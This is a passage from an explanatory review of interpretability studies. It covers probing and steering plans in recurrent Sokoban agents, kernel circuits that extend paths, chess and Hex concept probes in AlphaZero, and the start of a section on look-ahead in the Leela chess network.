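| Approach, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Approach, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Push, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Push, 3-by-3 patch | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because it labelled almost every square NEVER. The patch baseline adds only the immediate neighbours, while the activations at one position can depend on the whole board. The small size of the probes is better evidence than these comparisons that the network, rather than the probe, computes the plan. A weighted sum of 32 activations cannot solve a Sokoban level, so those activations must already contain something close to the solution.

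Larger patches help the baseline much more than they help the activation probes. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores most of the information about a square at the matching position. The approach direction in layer 1 is a partial exception, since a larger patch raises its score from 0.80 to 0.88.

They also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves by training probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Although these probes had 10,240 weights, they did only slightly better than the observation baseline. The network may still encode a list of moves nonlinearly, but the plan that linear probes can decode is more like a map with arrows on it. Such a map does not specify the order of the moves, such as which box the agent will push first.

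### Examples of plans taking shape

To see how these maps develop, the researchers applied the probes after each internal pass or move and drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board. They designed the levels to make the plans easy to follow, and showed five examples of each pattern.

In some examples, a chain of arrows starts at a box and grows toward a target. In others, it starts at a target and grows backward until it meets a box. Several chains can grow during the same pass. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a route from both ends at once.

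The arrows also change when a route will not work. In one level, the first decoded route takes a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent from reaching another box and target. A few passes later, the arrows show a longer route that leaves the corridor open. In other levels, two chains initially lead to the same target, and one then switches to a free target.

The researchers also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a decoded route, the arrows shifted to a route around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows shifted to the shorter route in three examples and did not change in two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

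These examples make a search process plausible, but they do not show how common it is. The researchers chose which levels and which layer to display, and they do not count how often chains grow backward or how often a bad route disappears. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in the weights of a similar network, as described in "From probes to circuits in the Sokoban network".

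### Measuring the effect of extra time

For a more systematic test, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. These "thinking steps" gave the network 15 extra passes before it had to move. The macro F1 of the decoded plan rose over the 15 passes in every layer.

Bush explains in *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, an online account of the project, that this helps distinguish planning from recall. An agent that only remembered successful sequences of moves would not necessarily form better plans if it had to wait.

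The macro F1 measures how well the plan matches what the agent goes on to do. The researchers treat it as a measure of the plan's quality, but it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad route. The evidence that the plans improve is that the agent also solves more levels after waiting.

One set of levels connects the two results. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns +1 but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if a search had to work back from the far end.

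In five examples with the longest corridors, the decoded path at first leads the agent straight into the nearby box. Over the following passes, a path grows backward from the far box. When it reaches the corridor entrance, the first push changes and the agent clears the way.

The agent probably fails because it is not able to finish working out the consequences before it moves, not because it cares more about the quick reward than about solving the level. The same network, with the same weights, gives up the quick reward if it has a few more passes before it moves. The decoded path also supports this explanation by showing how far the calculation had got when the agent moved.

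### Steering the agent onto longer routes

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, the researchers added the probe's weights to the cell state. If g is the set of 32 activations at a square, and w_k is the probe's row of weights for label k, the edit is

g′ = g + w_k

They designed two sets of 200 levels. Each set contains 25 layouts, each in eight rotations and reflections. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can take a short or a long path to the part of the board with the boxes. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the shorter option.

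At every step, the researchers added the NEVER vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the square at the start of the long route until the agent had entered it or pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | Agent-Shortcut, random probes | Box-Shortcut, trained probes | Box-Shortcut, random probes |
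|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than the random ones in every case, so the agent evidently responds to something close to what they decode. But the random probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results in the Agent-Shortcut levels varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five probes. Some random vectors must have worked well, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can send the agent the other way. The result for boxes in layer 3 is therefore the clearest, because random vectors almost never worked there.

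Leaving out the NEVER vectors and marking only the long route lowered success in both sets of levels, but much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels. In those levels, the NEVER vector may mainly block the short path. For boxes, the direction vector has more effect on its own, which is better evidence that the agent follows the decoded direction.

The researchers also decoded the plan again after the edit. Adding w_k at a square automatically raises the probe's score for label k there by ‖w_k‖², but in their examples the arrows also changed along parts of the long route that they had not edited. The network seems to have built the rest of a new plan around the edit.

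The same method can improve the agent's play. In 200 levels like those with the blocked corridor, the agent solved none without thinking steps. It solved some of them when the researchers marked the mouth of the corridor as a square that the agent would enter, or marked the nearby box for a push out of the way. The success rates, which the researchers show only in graphs, depended on the layer. In layer 2, marking the agent's path worked well, while marking the box's push worked no better than a random vector. In layer 3, marking the push worked much better than marking the path.

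Supplying one missing piece of the plan had much the same effect as giving the agent more time. This is further evidence that the agent failed these levels because its plan was incomplete.

### During training and in other networks

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and fitted new probes to each one. Macro F1 rose during training, mostly early on, so the network's fixed architecture alone does not explain the high scores. Checkpoints with more accurate probes also gained more from thinking steps, measured by how many extra levels they solved out of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels. This correlation is weak evidence that the decoded plan produces the gain, because many abilities improve together early in training.

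They also examined three other networks trained on Sokoban. One has a single ConvLSTM layer with nine passes per move, and another has nine layers with one pass. The third is a ResNet, a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers. They could decode both concepts from all three networks and use trained vectors to steer them onto longer routes. In the ResNet, probes for the push direction improved until about the tenth block and probes for the approach direction until about the sixteenth. The network may first compute where the boxes should go and then how the agent can reach them.

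In two of these networks, the best place to decode the plan differed from the best place to change it. Probes on the nine-layer network decoded pushes somewhat better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but edits to box routes worked much better in layer 6. In the ResNet, edits were highly successful in the first block, although probes did better on later blocks. The nine-layer network may have already used the plan by layer 8, so the information there no longer affects its choice of route. Researchers who only probed these networks might have picked the wrong layer as the source of the agent's decisions.

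The results are weaker for a DRC agent trained on Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts. The researchers found little sign of the approach direction, and did better only when they limited the prediction to the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, but the researchers did not report any steering tests in this game.

### Does a planned push show what the agent is after?

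The decoded plan can show which target a box is heading for before the agent has moved. This is most useful when the agent fails. If a box gets stuck against a wall, its position does not show whether the agent was taking it to a target. If the decoded plan contains a route from the box to a target, but the agent cannot complete that route, this would point to a mistake in planning.

The plan can also show which parts of the agent's behaviour stay fixed when circumstances change. After Bush and colleagues added a wall, most of the new routes they describe still led to the same target. When they removed the agent from the board, so that nothing could move the boxes, the arrows still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels the arrows later vanished. They take this as evidence that the network searches for routes in order to connect boxes and targets. The result is hard to explain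 if the activations only forecast the agent's next moves.

However, neither concept shows why a route ends where it does. On the nine-square board, the target has the same two labels as unused floor. Researchers infer the target from where the arrows stop, and the arrows would look the same whether the network assigns value to filled targets or has just learned to extend routes until they reach one. In *pacing outside the box rnns learn to plan in sokoban*, a forum post about another DRC agent, the researchers say they ultimately want to find where networks evaluate plans, as part of a longer-term effort to understand the networks' goals.

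The steering tests do not settle this either, because they changed the route but counted as successes only if the agent still put every box on a target. Researchers could instead mark a route that ends on bare floor next to a target. If the agent left the box there, the decoded plan would control where boxes go even when the destination is useless. If the network extended the route by one square to reach the target, or replaced the route, some part of its computation would have to favour routes that end on targets, which would be much better evidence of what the agent is trying to achieve.

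## From probes to circuits in the Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent on levels they had designed with one short and one long route. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another network of the same design and edited its activations on difficult standard puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues then examined that network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* to find out how it forms its plan.

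The network has 1.29 million weights and was trained for two billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues' agent. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. Unlike the earlier agent, it had no action for standing still, and it lost 0.1 points on every step.

### Edits on difficult levels

The 2024 paper used linear probes to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square, the direction in which the agent would next leave it, which box the agent would push next, and which target it would fill next. The researchers then edited the activations to change a probe's answer and counted how often the agent's action changed to match. If p is the probe's weights for the new answer and α is the score that answer should reach, the edit is

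h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h)

This raises the score to α, or leaves the activations alone if the score is already higher.

| Probe | F1 | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For the box-direction probe's best case, the researchers tried each of the three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box obviously stuck. The average is lower largely because the agent tended to ignore edits that would have made the puzzle unsolvable. Some edits may also have failed because they changed only one square and left contradictory information at other squares.

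The box-direction probe probably had the strongest effect because the network works out the agent's moves from the planned pushes. If so, changing the agent's direction at one square does little while the plan for the boxes stays the same. The same probe could also predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

The next-target probe had the lowest scores in every column, although it relates most directly to what the agent is trying to achieve. The network may not store "this target is next" separately, since a path from a box to a target already implies it.

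### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its score and changes nothing on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it is usually gaining time to complete its plan.

They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 of 51.1% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68.1% at the same timesteps outside cycles. The F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. But a worse plan has more room to improve, so these figures alone do not show that the cycles help.

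The interventions are more convincing. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent took the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, while the total time they spent cycling or standing still stayed roughly constant.

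Six thinking steps also raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. When the agent needed this extra time to solve a level but didn't get it, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. This supports Bush and colleagues' explanation that an incomplete plan causes such failures.

The agent may pace in cycles without representing that it is doing so. A probe for whether it was in a cycle had an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a cycle. Training could have favoured moves that delay a risky push even if the network doesn't represent the delay.

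### Finding the plan in single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the network's output channels by eye, after correcting for many being offset from the board by a square or two. In 20 channels, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box from there in one particular direction. Ten more indicate the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 "path channels". Of the other 37, eight hold the next action, eight mainly mark targets, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

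Short-term path channels indicate moves within about ten steps, and long-term ones indicate moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. After the first push, information about the second moves into a short-term channel. The plan therefore contains some information about the order of moves, which Bush and colleagues' labels omit.

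To test their grouping, the researchers erased what the chosen channels had stored at the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current observation and the remaining channels. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

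The labels are only approximate. A regression on visible objects and future moves predicted the box-movement channels with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.48 for the combined channels, not much higher than the 0.40 for channels without a label. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because a simple regression cannot account for routes that the network computes and then discards.

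Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the best case of the earlier box-direction probe. For the agent's own moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation" because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-direction results support this conclusion, but it is too strong for the box-direction probe, because the probe's margin of error overlaps with that of the channels.

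### Building a path of four squares

Suppose a corridor has four squares, A to D from left to right, with a box on A and a target on D. The agent has to push the box right from A, B and C. The channel for pushes to the right should therefore become high on those three squares and stay low on D.

The network first marks the ends of the path. Small windows of weights, called kernels, respond to boxes and targets in the image. They activate the channel at A, where the box is, and at C, because pushing a box right from C would put it on the target.

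Other kernels then extend the path from both ends. A forward kernel passes part of each activation one square to the right, where the push would take the box. A backward kernel passes part of it one square to the left, where the box would have to come from. If r(x) is the activation at square x, a simplified update with invented weights is

r′(x) = r(x) + ½ r(x − 1) + ½ r(x + 1) + e(x)

Here x − 1 is the square to the left, x + 1 is the square to the right, and e(x) is a correction for objects on the board. The activations start at (1, 0, 1, 0). B receives ½ from A and ½ from C, so the two ends of the path meet there. D also receives ½ from C, but the target contributes e(D) = −½, so the path does not extend to D. The result is (1, 1, 1, 0), as required. The real kernels cover 3 by 3 squares, and the network also limits how large the activations can grow.

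At corners, "turn" kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path usually turns only where it cannot continue straight.

### Withdrawing a blocked path

Now suppose D is a wall and the target is somewhere below. A path to the right may still grow from A through B and C, but the wall gives D a negative activation. The backward kernel passes this negative value to C, then B, then A. If it outweighs the positive activation along the path, the path disappears.

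If the box can also go down from A, the channel for downward pushes may be active there too. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the strongest suppresses the rest. Once the path to the right weakens, the downward path can take over.

The researchers tested how the network withdraws blocked paths on a 20-by-20 level. When they forced the negative activations at a wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked path and planned a route through the wall.

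They then searched 512 levels for cases in which part of a plan lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

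### What the circuit adds to a probe

Unlike a probe, a circuit account identifies which components write and read the information. In the Sokoban network, the image kernels and extension kernels write the plan for the boxes. The agent-movement channels read this plan, shifted by one square because the agent pushes from behind the box. Another four channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and four more spread that move across the board for the output layers.

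Edits to these last four channels changed the action as intended in 99.7% of cases. The channels contain only the next move, so this success rate does not make them a better record of the plan. An intervention can score highly just because the edit was close to the output.

Researchers still need interventions to confirm a circuit, since a connection between two channels may be too weak to matter. But the weights help them predict which interventions should work. For example, the network fails on a simple zigzag puzzle when the board is larger than 15 by 15. On another large level that it fails, the activations representing the path fade as the path gets longer. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzag puzzles up to 25 by 25. The network had apparently failed because it could not sustain a long path, and the stronger kernels corrected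 this without giving it a new goal.

The circuit also shows that the network registers where the targets are, which the decoded arrows did not establish. Bush and colleagues' scheme gives targets the same labels as unused floor, but the weights make paths start growing backwards from targets and stop any path that reaches one.

The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found similar channels and kernels in them. All five have the same design and play the same game, so other designs may plan differently.

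### Does the network search?

These papers agree that the agent uses a plan but disagree about whether it finds the plan by searching. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not do this.

They had found no evidence that the network represents several plans at once, or a value for each. Probes on whole layers could predict the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly, but they probably did so by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. The number of thinking steps a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

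Bush and colleagues use a looser definition of planning, in which an agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their evidence for evaluation is that decoded routes change when they turn out to be blocked or inferior. A network could produce these changes by repairing a single route, without comparing it to another.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* provides some of the evidence missing in 2024. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one then suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. The weights also confirm that paths grow from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from decoded examples.

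Whether the network evaluates these routes depends on what the strength of an activation measures. Targets raise it and obstacles lower it, so it partly reflects whether a route is possible, but it does not seem to reflect the penalty for each step. In a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, the researchers started the network with both routes partly complete. The network chose the longer route when each needed two more squares, but chose the shorter route when the longer one needed three and the shorter one needed two. It seems to favour whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter one.

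Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the activations to a value function. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for this broad claim is weaker than the strong evidence that the network finds paths from both ends. The competition they describe is between directions at a single square, which need not involve comparing the outcomes of whole solutions. Moving the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason, and they cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

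## Chess and Hex concepts in AlphaZero

Any search by the Sokoban network would have to happen inside the network, which makes it hard to detect. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has a separate search procedure that runs on top of its network. When AlphaZero responds correctly to a threat, the network may have detected the threat, or the search may have found the reply by trying out moves.

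For each position, the network outputs a probability p(a) for every move a and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both outputs. It tries sequences of moves from the current position, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and concentrates on the moves that look best. During training, AlphaZero tried 800 such sequences before each move.

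Training starts from random weights and adjusts the network to reduce

L = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

where z is the actual result of the game and π(a) is the probability the search gave to move a. (The full formula also penalizes large weights.) The first term makes the value estimate more accurate. The second makes the network imitate the search, so a fact that only the search can exploit at first may later enter the network. The value estimate also matters more here than in the maze and CoinRun agents, because the search uses it to choose moves during play.

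### Decoding chess concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) tested whether AlphaZero's network encodes facts that chess players consider important. The researchers probed only the network, not the search. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position, such as 1 if the player to move has a pair of bishops and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions with a hand-written formula, and programmed 116 more themselves.

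The network has 20 layers, each with 256 channels of 8 by 8 positions, or 16,384 activations. For concepts with a range of values, the researchers fitted a linear probe to a layer's activations h by minimizing

(1/N) Σ (w·h + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

over N positions. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, so the second term pushes most weights to zero and makes the probe rely on few activations. They scored the probes by

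r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1.

The positions came from 100,000 human games. Each training set had at most 100,000 positions, or about one per game, so few test positions should have close copies in the training data.

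The researchers fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and training checkpoint, and plotted the scores on a grid of layers against training time. The grid includes two controls, the input (layer 0), which gives the observation baseline, and the untrained network (step 0). As a third control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

For many concepts, both baselines were low and the scores began to rise after about 32,000 of the million training steps. A second training run gave similar results. The researchers show most scores only in graphs, but they describe these patterns:

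| Concept | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps on |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could checkmate at once if it were their turn | Accuracy rises throughout the network |
| Threats | Stockfish's score for threats to pieces | Peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Material | Stockfish's score for the pieces on the board | Drops in later layers after 100,000 steps |
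| Pawns on the bishop's colour | How many of a player's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as their only bishop | Low even at its peak |

The mate-threat result is the most relevant to whether the network represents facts that matter for winning. Detecting such a threat requires computing what the opponent could do next, which a weighted sum of a few activations could not do alone. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search. "Future moves in the Leela chess network" covers longer look-ahead in a similar network.

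The gradual rise across layers also makes sense because each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop's long diagonal takes several layers to cross the board. Captures by nearby pieces should therefore become decodable before captures by distant ones.

A probe can beat the observation baseline even when the network has computed something easy. McGrath and colleagues also probed for the difference between the two sides' material, using the values that beginners learn (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen). This difference is a weighted sum of the input, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute it exactly. But the penalty on their probes' weights kept the probes from using enough of the input, so they could predict the difference only after the network was trained. The network had gathered the information into a few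 activations, which is useful but much easier than detecting a threat of mate.

### Low scores and informative errors

The penalty can also make a probe miss information that is present. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that marks the square of any queen the player can capture. A sparse probe might give weight only to the squares where this happens most often and miss captures elsewhere, even though the channel is always accurate. They suspect a similar problem with pawns, which account for a disproportionate share of the poorly predicted concepts. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe has to combine information from more squares.

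The drop in later layers for threats and material may occur because the network uses the information and then discards it, or because it converts the information into a form that a linear probe cannot decode. Either way, researchers who probed only the last layer would have underestimated what the network had computed.

Some errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score are evidence that AlphaZero's network encodes information that the score leaves out. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe was most wrong. In all 12 of those where its prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them.

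### A good fit does not show use

Since every concept can be computed from the board position, a high probe score is only weak evidence that the network uses the concept. The probe may also be detecting something else that correlates with the concept, and testing on new positions does not rule this out if the correlation holds there too.

Changing one fact about the board without changing another is difficult in chess. Suppose a rook is attacking a queen that stands in front of its own king. If researchers move the queen out of the rook's path to end the threat to it, the king is in check. McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the activations instead, but warn that this could produce combinations the network never encounters in normal play. They did not try it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), the journal version of the study, states that the study's method shows correlation,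 not causation.

They did test how the concepts relate to the network's value estimate. They computed six Stockfish concepts for each position and fitted weights to predict v:

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Material began to predict the value estimate after about 16,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000. In a similar regression on how many of each piece were on the board, the weights settled close to the standard piece values.

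Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author, noticed a similar order in AlphaZero's games. Before he saw the other results, he compared the versions from 16,000 and 32,000 training steps and found that the earlier one often lost because it misjudged material. The main improvement he found between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

This is reasonable evidence that material affects how AlphaZero plays. However, the regression measures material from the board, not from the activations, so it does not show that the network uses the activations the probe found. The study provides strong evidence that mate threats are easy to decode from the network's activations, but no direct evidence that the network uses this information, since nobody changed those activations to see whether AlphaZero would stop defending.

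### Playing by a concept before encoding it

Hex is a simpler game. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to build an unbroken chain between their own two sides wins. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of whether an agent could use what the probes decoded. Their agent has AlphaZero's design but a much smaller network, with eight layers of 512 units, and plays on a 9 by 9 board.

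The Hex study uses nine patterns that experienced players recognize. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Six other patterns also help a player connect pieces or block the opponent. The last two concern cells that neither player should fill. A dead cell cannot affect the result whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already.

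For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random, and trained linear probes to tell them apart. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, ran the network on these scrambled boards, and trained new probes on the activations. Scrambling preserves all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. Selectivity, here the difference in accuracy between the two probes, therefore measures how much the network's processing of real Hex patterns helps the probe. This control is less effective at detecting memorization than Hewitt and Liang's random labels, because it leaves the labels unchanged.

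Selectivity was high when the pattern was connected to the edges of the board, so that using it would win the game, and slightly lower when the pattern was not yet connected. The final layers best represented the immediately winning patterns, while the middle layers best represented the others. The network may choose its move in the final layers, though the researchers did not test this.

The behavioural tests use 100 boards for each pattern. In a bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent must fill the other or lose. The agent passes a test of dead or captured cells if it leaves them empty while playing out the rest of the game against itself.

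By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. It began to pass the tests about halfway through training, generally before the probes began to improve. At first, the agent with search also passed more often than the network alone. The researchers conclude that the search finds the patterns and the network then learns them by imitating the search.

We would expect this from the way AlphaZero trains. In a forced position, the search can find the correct reply by trying it and reaching a win, even if the network does not represent a bridge. A correct move by the whole program is therefore weak evidence that its network represents the pattern that makes the move correct.

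The exact order of the improvements is less certain than the general explanation. The researchers dated the start of each improvement by a 5% rise over its starting value, but a 5% rise in boards passed and a 5% rise in probe accuracy don't represent the same amount of learning. A more sensitive probe might also have found the patterns earlier. The agent had begun to rate the correct move well above the average move even before it reliably chose the correct one.

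An agent that only knows how to interrupt winning chains might pass the tests of helpful patterns, because the opponent is about to complete such a chain in every one. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the agent did better on some patterns than on others. They did not test whether the agent plays the wrong move on the boards where the probe fails to find the pattern.

### Wasted moves in Hex

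The decoding and play results are hardest to interpret for dead and captured cells, the two patterns the agent should avoid filling. Probes decoded these cells less well than the other patterns, and at the end of training the agent still filled them in 25% of tests. The agent may not represent these cells as useless, or it may do so but have no reason to avoid them, because a wasted move doesn't affect the outcome when the agent is winning anyway.

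The agent's other moves support the second explanation. Its reward depends only on the result, with no penalty for taking longer. In one position, Black could win immediately, but the search usually preferred a move that guaranteed a win on the next turn. In another, Black had a certain win and the agent valued most moves above 0.98. It took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games from that position.

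The agent's training goal did not include speed, so an observer who assumed that it wanted to win quickly would mistakenly think it had overlooked the winning move. The researchers therefore built the other tests so that the agent would lose if it did not use the pattern. When they left out the opponent's threat, the agent passed the tests less often.

The low probe scores do not settle the question about dead cells. If filling a dead cell rarely changes the result, training does little to make the network represent that the cell is dead. A better test would use positions in which a wasted move loses the game. If the network, run without search, still favored dead cells in those positions, it probably would not be representing them as useless.

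### Extracting concepts that have no name

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to define. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead looked for unnamed concepts in the chess version of AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They started from cases in which the search preferred one sequence of moves to another, and assumed that the preferred sequence contained more of some concept. Let h⁺_t be the network's activations at step t of the preferred sequence, and h⁻_t those at the same step of the rejected one. They looked for a direction u with few non-zero entries such that

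u·h⁺_t ≥ u·h⁻_t at every step t

For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero selected different moves as best.

A direction can easily fit one position but not apply to others, because there are thousands of activations and comparatively few inequalities. The researchers therefore trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on other positions that matched each direction. They kept the direction only if this training helped the weaker version choose AlphaZero's moves in further positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the examples they show, the weaker versions learned more from the matching positions than from random ones. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remaining directions because activations from AlphaZero's own games did not represent them better than activations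 from human games.

They also checked whether changing the activations could affect play. For this they used puzzles with known strategic themes, found a direction u for each theme, and edited the activations h:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αβ(‖h‖ / ‖u‖)u

The network, running without search, then solved more of the puzzles, and the gains were larger for directions that had fitted held-out data better. This suggests that the network can use what these directions encode.

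However, the edit shrinks the original activations as well as adding along u. At the best overall value of β, 0.01, it shrinks them by 100 times as much as it adds. The shrinking could affect the move by itself. It is the same for every theme, but different themes have different puzzles, so comparing good and bad directions does not fully separate the two effects. A control that only shrinks the activations would help separate them.

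### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, including Kramnik, first solved puzzles based on three or four of the unnamed concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in those positions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one such puzzle, most players would press an attack near the enemy king, while AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board.

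The number of correct answers below follows from the percentages and the number of puzzles in each round.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. No grandmaster practised on unrelated positions for comparison, so some of the gain could also come from familiarity with AlphaZero's style. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version, says more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement".

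The results for individual concepts also varied. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before training and two of four afterwards. Another found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about using extra space instead of winning back material, but missed it in a later puzzle based on the same concept. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so counting only the chosen move underestimates what they noticed.

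The teaching results suggest that at least some of the directions pick out positions with something useful in common, but they do not show that AlphaZero chooses its moves because of those directions. Any direction that tracks how well a player is doing could satisfy many of the inequalities, because the search tends to select sequences that lead to better positions. A more direct test would remove one of the unnamed directions from the activations during the search and check whether AlphaZero switches to the sequence of moves it had rejected.

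## Future moves in the Leela chess network

McGrath and colleagues inferred that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead, because they could decode threats of mate from it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero, looks further ahead. They ran the network without the search, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single pass over the current position.

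### A transformer with one position per square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares of the board. In every layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, 64 × 64 = 4,096 in all. The weight determines how much information flows from one square to the other. A small feedforward network then updates each square's activations separately.

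In its final step, the network scores each move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might similarly store future moves at the squares they involve.

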